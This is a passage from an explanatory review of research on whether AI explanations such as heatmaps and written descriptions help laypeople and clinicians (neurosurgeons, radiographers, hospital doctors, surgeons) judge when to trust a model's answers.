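None of these differences was significant. The experiment gave no sign that highlights made people better at catching errors, but with only 15 or 16 people per group, it could easily have missed a benefit or harm of several points. Across all groups, including those who saw written explanations or no explanation, people accepted 95% of the model's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones.

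People's ratings of the highlights were a poor guide to their usefulness. Participants rated human highlights as significantly more helpful than either kind of machine highlight, and more than a point higher than Integrated Gradients on a five-point scale. Yet the group with Integrated Gradients had the highest score and took longer than the group with human highlights. Pafla and colleagues suggest that unconvincing highlights made people check the answers more carefully. This explanation is speculative because the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

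They also found that people who reported more trust in the AI made worse judgements (a correlation of −0.38). This is partly a result of the design, since half of the AI's answers were wrong and a trusting person would have done better with a more accurate AI.

Like Ray and colleagues, the researchers think people judge a heatmap by whether it marks what they would have marked themselves. Highlights would then be most reassuring when the model and the reader have misunderstood the passage in the same way, because the reader would see her own misreading highlighted and have even less reason to reconsider.

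The version of BERT in this experiment has about 335 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It copies its answers from the passage, so checking them is a different task from checking a chatbot's long, freely written answer. The passages had at most 175 words, so people could read them fairly quickly. Pafla and colleagues suggest that highlights might be more useful with longer texts, where finding the relevant sentence takes more work.

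Detecting a small benefit would require much larger experiments. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found only nine suitable studies and no significant improvement from adding explanations to an AI's advice. Effects can be as small as 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

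### How closely people look

People must look at an explanation for it to help them catch errors, but *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that they often barely do. The study's 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, based on a table of grades, finances and family background. For each of 15 students, participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

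Spillner and colleagues recorded people's own choice first, so they could count how often people gave up their answer for the AI's. This is clearer evidence of reliance than agreement alone, because a worker in Lai and Tan's experiment who ignored the model and guessed would still have agreed with it about half of the time.

Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw the important entries in the table highlighted in red and green. Two more groups saw the same kind of information as a bar chart or a written description. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time on average. Highlights didn't significantly change how often people switched, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. Bar charts and written descriptions both made people significantly more likely to switch.

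The formats aren't perfectly comparable. For the highlight group, the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance and made highlights to fit them, whereas the charts and text explained a real linear model. None of the explanations came from a neural network.

The more persuasive formats weren't clearly better at helping people tell good advice from bad. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read the text switched in 77% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

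People spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 45% of cases. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. To test attention, one of the later explanations included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of people missed it. The AI's suggestion in that case matched what every participant had already chosen, so they had little reason to read further. Vasconcelos et al. would expect this behavior, but it means an explanation is unlikely to help when a person and a model make the same mistake.

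Written explanations can do better when they tell people something they can check. In *BiasX* (2023), an experiment with more than 450 people, moderators saw short texts that spelled out the prejudice a post seemed to imply. The texts helped them recognise subtly toxic posts, which may contain no offensive word to highlight. A moderator can read the post and judge whether it really implies that prejudice. By contrast, the text in the dropout experiment described which facts about a student had mattered to the AI, which is much the same information that a heatmap gives.

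## Studies with doctors and other clinical staff

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special skill at the task and little to lose by getting it wrong. Doctors are trained for the task, and their mistakes can mean a missed cancer or an unnecessary operation. They can read a scan themselves and compare a heatmap with what they see. If heatmaps help anyone judge when to trust a model, they should help a specialist who knows what the disease looks like and where to expect it.

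Specialists are also harder to help than Mechanical Turk workers, because they make fewer mistakes for a model to correct.

Researchers have mostly studied clinicians away from patients. Clinicians interpret stored scans in reader studies and judge case descriptions, often with test results or images attached, in vignette studies. Neither affects anyone's treatment, so researchers can only learn how clinicians respond to heatmaps during a busy shift by observing a system in use.

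### What the studies measured

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review published in May 2026, covers 51 studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 (72.5%) used attribution methods, which usually produce heatmaps. Twenty used Grad-CAM, an attribution method. Only two studies used attention maps in the strict sense, and one of those also used Grad-CAM. Clinical research on heatmaps therefore deals almost entirely with attribution methods and provides little evidence about attention weights.

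The favourable count for trust mentioned earlier is typical of the review. The table covers all kinds of explanation, but only studies that explicitly measured the outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| They trusted the AI more | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| They found the explanation useful in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Their diagnoses or decisions improved | 34 | 23 (68%) |
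| The explanation protected them from the AI's errors | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Most of these studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias, but they gave that rating to any study with fewer than 10 clinicians, however well designed. They rated only eight as having a low risk.

In 21 of the 51 studies, clinicians inspected the explanations or answered questions about them, and nobody measured whether the explanations changed a diagnosis. Papers sometimes make claims about trust on this basis. In *Streamlit Application and Deep Learning Model for Brain Metastasis Monitoring*, for example, three specialists checked heatmaps against the scans, and the paper states that the heatmaps improved trust.

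Even the count of studies that found better decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because some studies compared clinicians who had an AI and its explanations with clinicians who had neither. Any benefit of the AI's answer then counts as a benefit of the explanation. In one of the reviewers' examples of a positive result, neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that improvement came before they saw a heatmap.

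The more rigorous studies were less encouraging. Karagoz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 97 clinicians in a study the review rates as low-risk. Participants said they understood and trusted Grad-CAM heatmaps, but the survey didn't test their diagnoses. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) tested the diagnoses of 28 clinicians using a breast cancer model. The researchers first showed them the AI's confidence, then added increasingly detailed maps of the tumour's location. Clinicians found the fuller explanations harder to understand and became less accurate, and their trust didn't change significantly.

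Clinicians may also overstate what they learn from a heatmap. In another low-risk study, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output and often rated their understanding higher than their actual comprehension.

### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024) separates the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the AI's answer. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training. Participants had to distinguish glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from lower-grade tumours of the same family on MRI scans. Each was asked to read 25 scans, and 29 participants finished.

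Participants first judged each scan on their own. They could revise their judgement after seeing a convolutional network's answer, and again after seeing a heatmap. The network was right on 22 of the 25 scans (88%). The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, not from attention weights. The researchers chose SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful to this network of the 16 attribution methods they compared.

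Participants were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the answer and the heatmap. The first improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.002) and the second was not (p = 0.35).

The review also reports that 31% of the changes prompted by the heatmaps were wrong. That is only 4 of 13 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 61%. After seeing only the AI's answer, participants had changed 44 judgements, 8 of them (18%) for the worse. The difference between 18% and 31% could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the heatmaps rarely changed participants' judgements, since they prompted only 13 changes across 759 judgements.

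The published counts also show what happened when the AI was wrong:

| | Neurosurgeons right on their own | Right with the AI's answer | Right with answer and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 judgements) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| AI wrong (89 judgements) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

Seeing the AI's answer helped participants when it was right and misled them when it was wrong. If the heatmaps had exposed the AI's errors, the figure in the last row would have returned to at least 56%. Instead, after seeing a heatmap, participants abandoned an error they shared with the AI three times and adopted one of its errors twice, a net gain of one correct judgement out of 89.

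The study may have missed some of the heatmap's effect because participants saw it only after they had already given a judgement twice. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to change an answer they have given. Showing the heatmap first, or to a separate group, might reveal more influence, whether helpful or harmful.

Participants also rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The average rose from 5.3 before they knew anything about the network to 6.7 after they saw a table of its test results, and was 6.6 after they had used it with heatmaps on the 25 scans. No group used the AI without heatmaps, so these ratings can't isolate the heatmaps' effect. The ratings also became more spread out (the standard deviation grew from 1.7 to 2.7), which suggests that some participants gained trust while others lost it.

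Interviews help explain why the heatmaps had so little effect. The heatmaps showed participants where to look, but not what the network had found there. One neurosurgeon wondered whether a bright area marked the dead tissue at the centre of a tumour, but a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere was not highlighted. Others asked why the map highlighted areas outside the tumour.

Participants also rated how closely each heatmap matched their own clinical judgement. Jin and colleagues print four examples, chosen to illustrate different combinations. One heatmap for a correct answer scored only 3.1 out of 10, and one for an incorrect answer scored 6.7, though the researchers question whether that scan's official label is right. A doctor who judged the AI's answers by how well the heatmaps matched her own view would have rejected the correct answer and accepted the incorrect one.

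Most participants seldom wanted to see a heatmap. When asked before each one appeared, 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of scans. They said yes more often when they disagreed with the AI. Similarly, people in the student dropout experiment spent longer on the AI's advice when it differed from their own judgment.

### Radiographers who disagreed with the heatmap

In the UK, some radiographers have extra training that qualifies them to write diagnostic reports on X-rays. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied how 12 of them judged X-rays of hands, arms and shoulders. Each participant judged 18 examinations, seeing first the images, then Grad-CAM heatmaps and finally the network's answer, which was either "pathology" or "no pathology". The network was convolutional, so the heatmaps did not show attention weights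 either.

When participants thought an image showed an abnormality, they compared its location with the heatmap. They disagreed completely with the heatmap in 66 of 144 cases (45.8%), agreed partly in 46 and agreed fully in 32. Yet the network's answer matched the participants' majority diagnosis in 26 of the 30 examinations, so it often gave the answer they expected while its heatmap highlighted a different area.

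Participants reported less trust in the AI when they disagreed with the heatmap. Trust was more strongly correlated with agreement with the heatmap (rank correlation 0.58) than with agreement with the network's answer (0.37). The review describes a similar reaction in a study by Gulum and colleagues (2024), in which ten radiologists who read prostate scans reported less trust because maps from several attribution methods located the lesions poorly.

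Whether the radiographers were right to lose trust depends on why the heatmaps missed the fractures. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so the network may have used a small fracture that the map failed to mark. In that case, the radiographers blamed the network for a fault in the map. Or the network may have relied on something irrelevant, which would be a good reason to distrust it even when its answer was correct. Rainey and colleagues didn't test whether the heatmaps showed what the network had used, so either explanation is possible.

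The loss of trust had no visible effect on decisions. Participants were asked whether the AI's feedback would change their diagnosis, and they answered yes in 2 of 216 responses, maybe in 35 and no in 179. (Two in 216 is 0.9%, but the paper gives 0.7% in one place and 1.1% in another.) Their trust in the AI was unrelated to whether they would change their diagnosis, with a correlation of −0.01.

The radiographers seldom had a reason to switch because the network mostly agreed with them, and they only reported what they would do. This evidence is too weak to conclude that experts ignore such systems. The researchers also had no independent diagnoses for these X-rays and used the participants' majority view as the correct answer, so the study can't show whether more switching would have helped patients. It had no group without heatmaps either, so it shows how trust varied with agreement but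 not whether heatmaps raised or lowered trust overall.

### Do explanations protect clinicians from a bad model?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave clinicians biased predictions to test whether explanations help when a model is seriously wrong. According to *An Exploratory Study*, which tested language models on urological images, the predictions were biased against elderly and obese patients, among others.

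The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two of the vignettes came without AI input, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own (HealthDay, 2023).

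Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over that baseline when clinicians used an ordinary model with its explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with the biased model, and the explanations did not prevent the harm, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2023). This is the strongest evidence so far on whether explanations protect clinicians, because the study was randomised and had more than ten times as many participants as the neurosurgeon study. The explanations were images, so the result applies to visual explanations, not specifically to attention weights.

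One likely reason is that heatmaps are poorly suited to revealing this kind of fault. A heatmap can mark part of a chest X-ray, but it can't show that the model diagnoses pneumonia too readily in patients over a certain age. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that researchers still have a lot to do before they can explain why a model makes a particular decision in a way clinicians understand.

Two further studies had similar results. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), whose work the review discusses but leaves out of its counts, collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand rather than generating them from attention weights or an attribution method. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024),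 physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

The two studies in the review that found a safety benefit were small and came from Cabitza and colleagues. Both studies had clinicians weigh alternatives before deciding, instead of showing them the usual single answer with one heatmap. In one, 10 clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

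### What surgeons want to know

Surgeons may have little time to interpret a heatmap during an operation. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons from 12 countries about an AI that outlines nerves, arteries and other structures on the video during pituitary surgery. A mistake in this surgery can be catastrophic because the pituitary gland lies close to the carotid arteries.

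The surgeons saw one still image with the AI's outlines, along with five kinds of extra information, one at a time. They rated each kind on a five-item scale from 1 to 5.

| Extra information | Average rating | "Shows me how accurate the AI prediction is" |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Certainty as a percentage for each structure | 4.08 | 4.38 |
| How closely the scene resembles the training images | 3.80 | 4.11 |
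| Two similar training images | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 | 3.53 |

The saliency map had the lowest average rating, significantly below both certainty displays but not significantly below the other two displays. When the surgeons ranked the displays by preference, the saliency map came second to last, ahead of the similar images. They didn't rank it significantly higher than the AI's outlines with no extra information (p = 0.071).

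The surgeons' main objection was that knowing where the AI's attention was focused didn't help them operate. One wrote, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". A certainty map could show them when the predicted edge of an artery was doubtful, so they would know to check it by another method. Some still worried that the certainty map would clutter their view during surgery.

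Another surgeon objected that the saliency map mostly highlighted obvious boundaries and neglected the transitional areas, which are the most dangerous. But Khan and colleagues had drawn all the displays in graphics software, without using a network, and told the surgeons that dark blue showed where the model "focuses most of its attention". The surgeons were therefore partly criticising how the map was drawn, and a computed heatmap might have marked other areas. The high scores for certainty also reflect how useful surgeons think such information would be, not whether a real system's certainty would be accurate. Khan and colleagues cite later simulations which suggest that certainty displays may help surgeons match their trust to the AI's reliability.

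The low ranking of similar images also complicates one of the review's main conclusions, that example-based explanations work better for clinicians than heatmaps. The review's strongest evidence was an experiment by Mertes and colleagues (2022), in which 118 people saw LIME maps, LRP maps or versions of an image altered to change the AI's answer. The altered images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, although the review counts them among its 861 clinicians, and what helps a layperson understand an X-ray may only distract a surgeon during an operation.

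### Evidence from systems in use

Few researchers have studied clinicians using explanations while treating patients. Only 4 of the review's 51 studies (8%) are in its category for prospective clinical use, which includes "real or near-real" encounters with patients. The review describes just one as a real-time deployment in routine care.

Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an AI that looked for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays and displayed Grad-CAM heatmaps. According to the review, the model was highly accurate but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Because they received the AI's answers and the heatmaps together, the effect of the heatmaps can't be isolated. Still, the study shows that a hospital can install an accurate system with explanations without affecting doctors' decisions. The physicians may have been confident already, or had other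 evidence, such as symptoms and laboratory tests, that participants in a reader study never see.

The other three studies in that category had different aims and results:

- Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a system that grades narrowing of the carotid artery from ultrasound video. Diagnoses improved significantly at three centres, although this again doesn't separate the explanation from the AI's answer.
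- Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of fetal ultrasound scans with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The explanations referred to anatomical landmarks and image quality rather than using heatmaps, and clinicians judged them useful in roughly three-quarters of cases.
- Pham and colleagues (2025) tested a chest X-ray system that models where radiologists look. This is one of the two studies in the review that used attention maps, but the review doesn't report separately how those maps affected radiologists' trust or decisions.

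Research on clinical AI in general has the same shortage. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found only 11 designed to examine how a system is put into practice. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied at least partly on clinicians' own reports, 17 recorded behaviour, and only 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's reliability. Explanations again had mixed effects. Many studies reported that they helped clinicians interpret the AI or diagnose more accurately, but several found that some formats added mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the AI too much.

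Nobody yet knows how clinicians' reactions to heatmaps change with experience. None of the 51 studies in the imaging review followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned which heatmaps to distrust, stopped looking at them, or became less able to read scans without them. The reviewers also found almost no measurements of patient outcomes.
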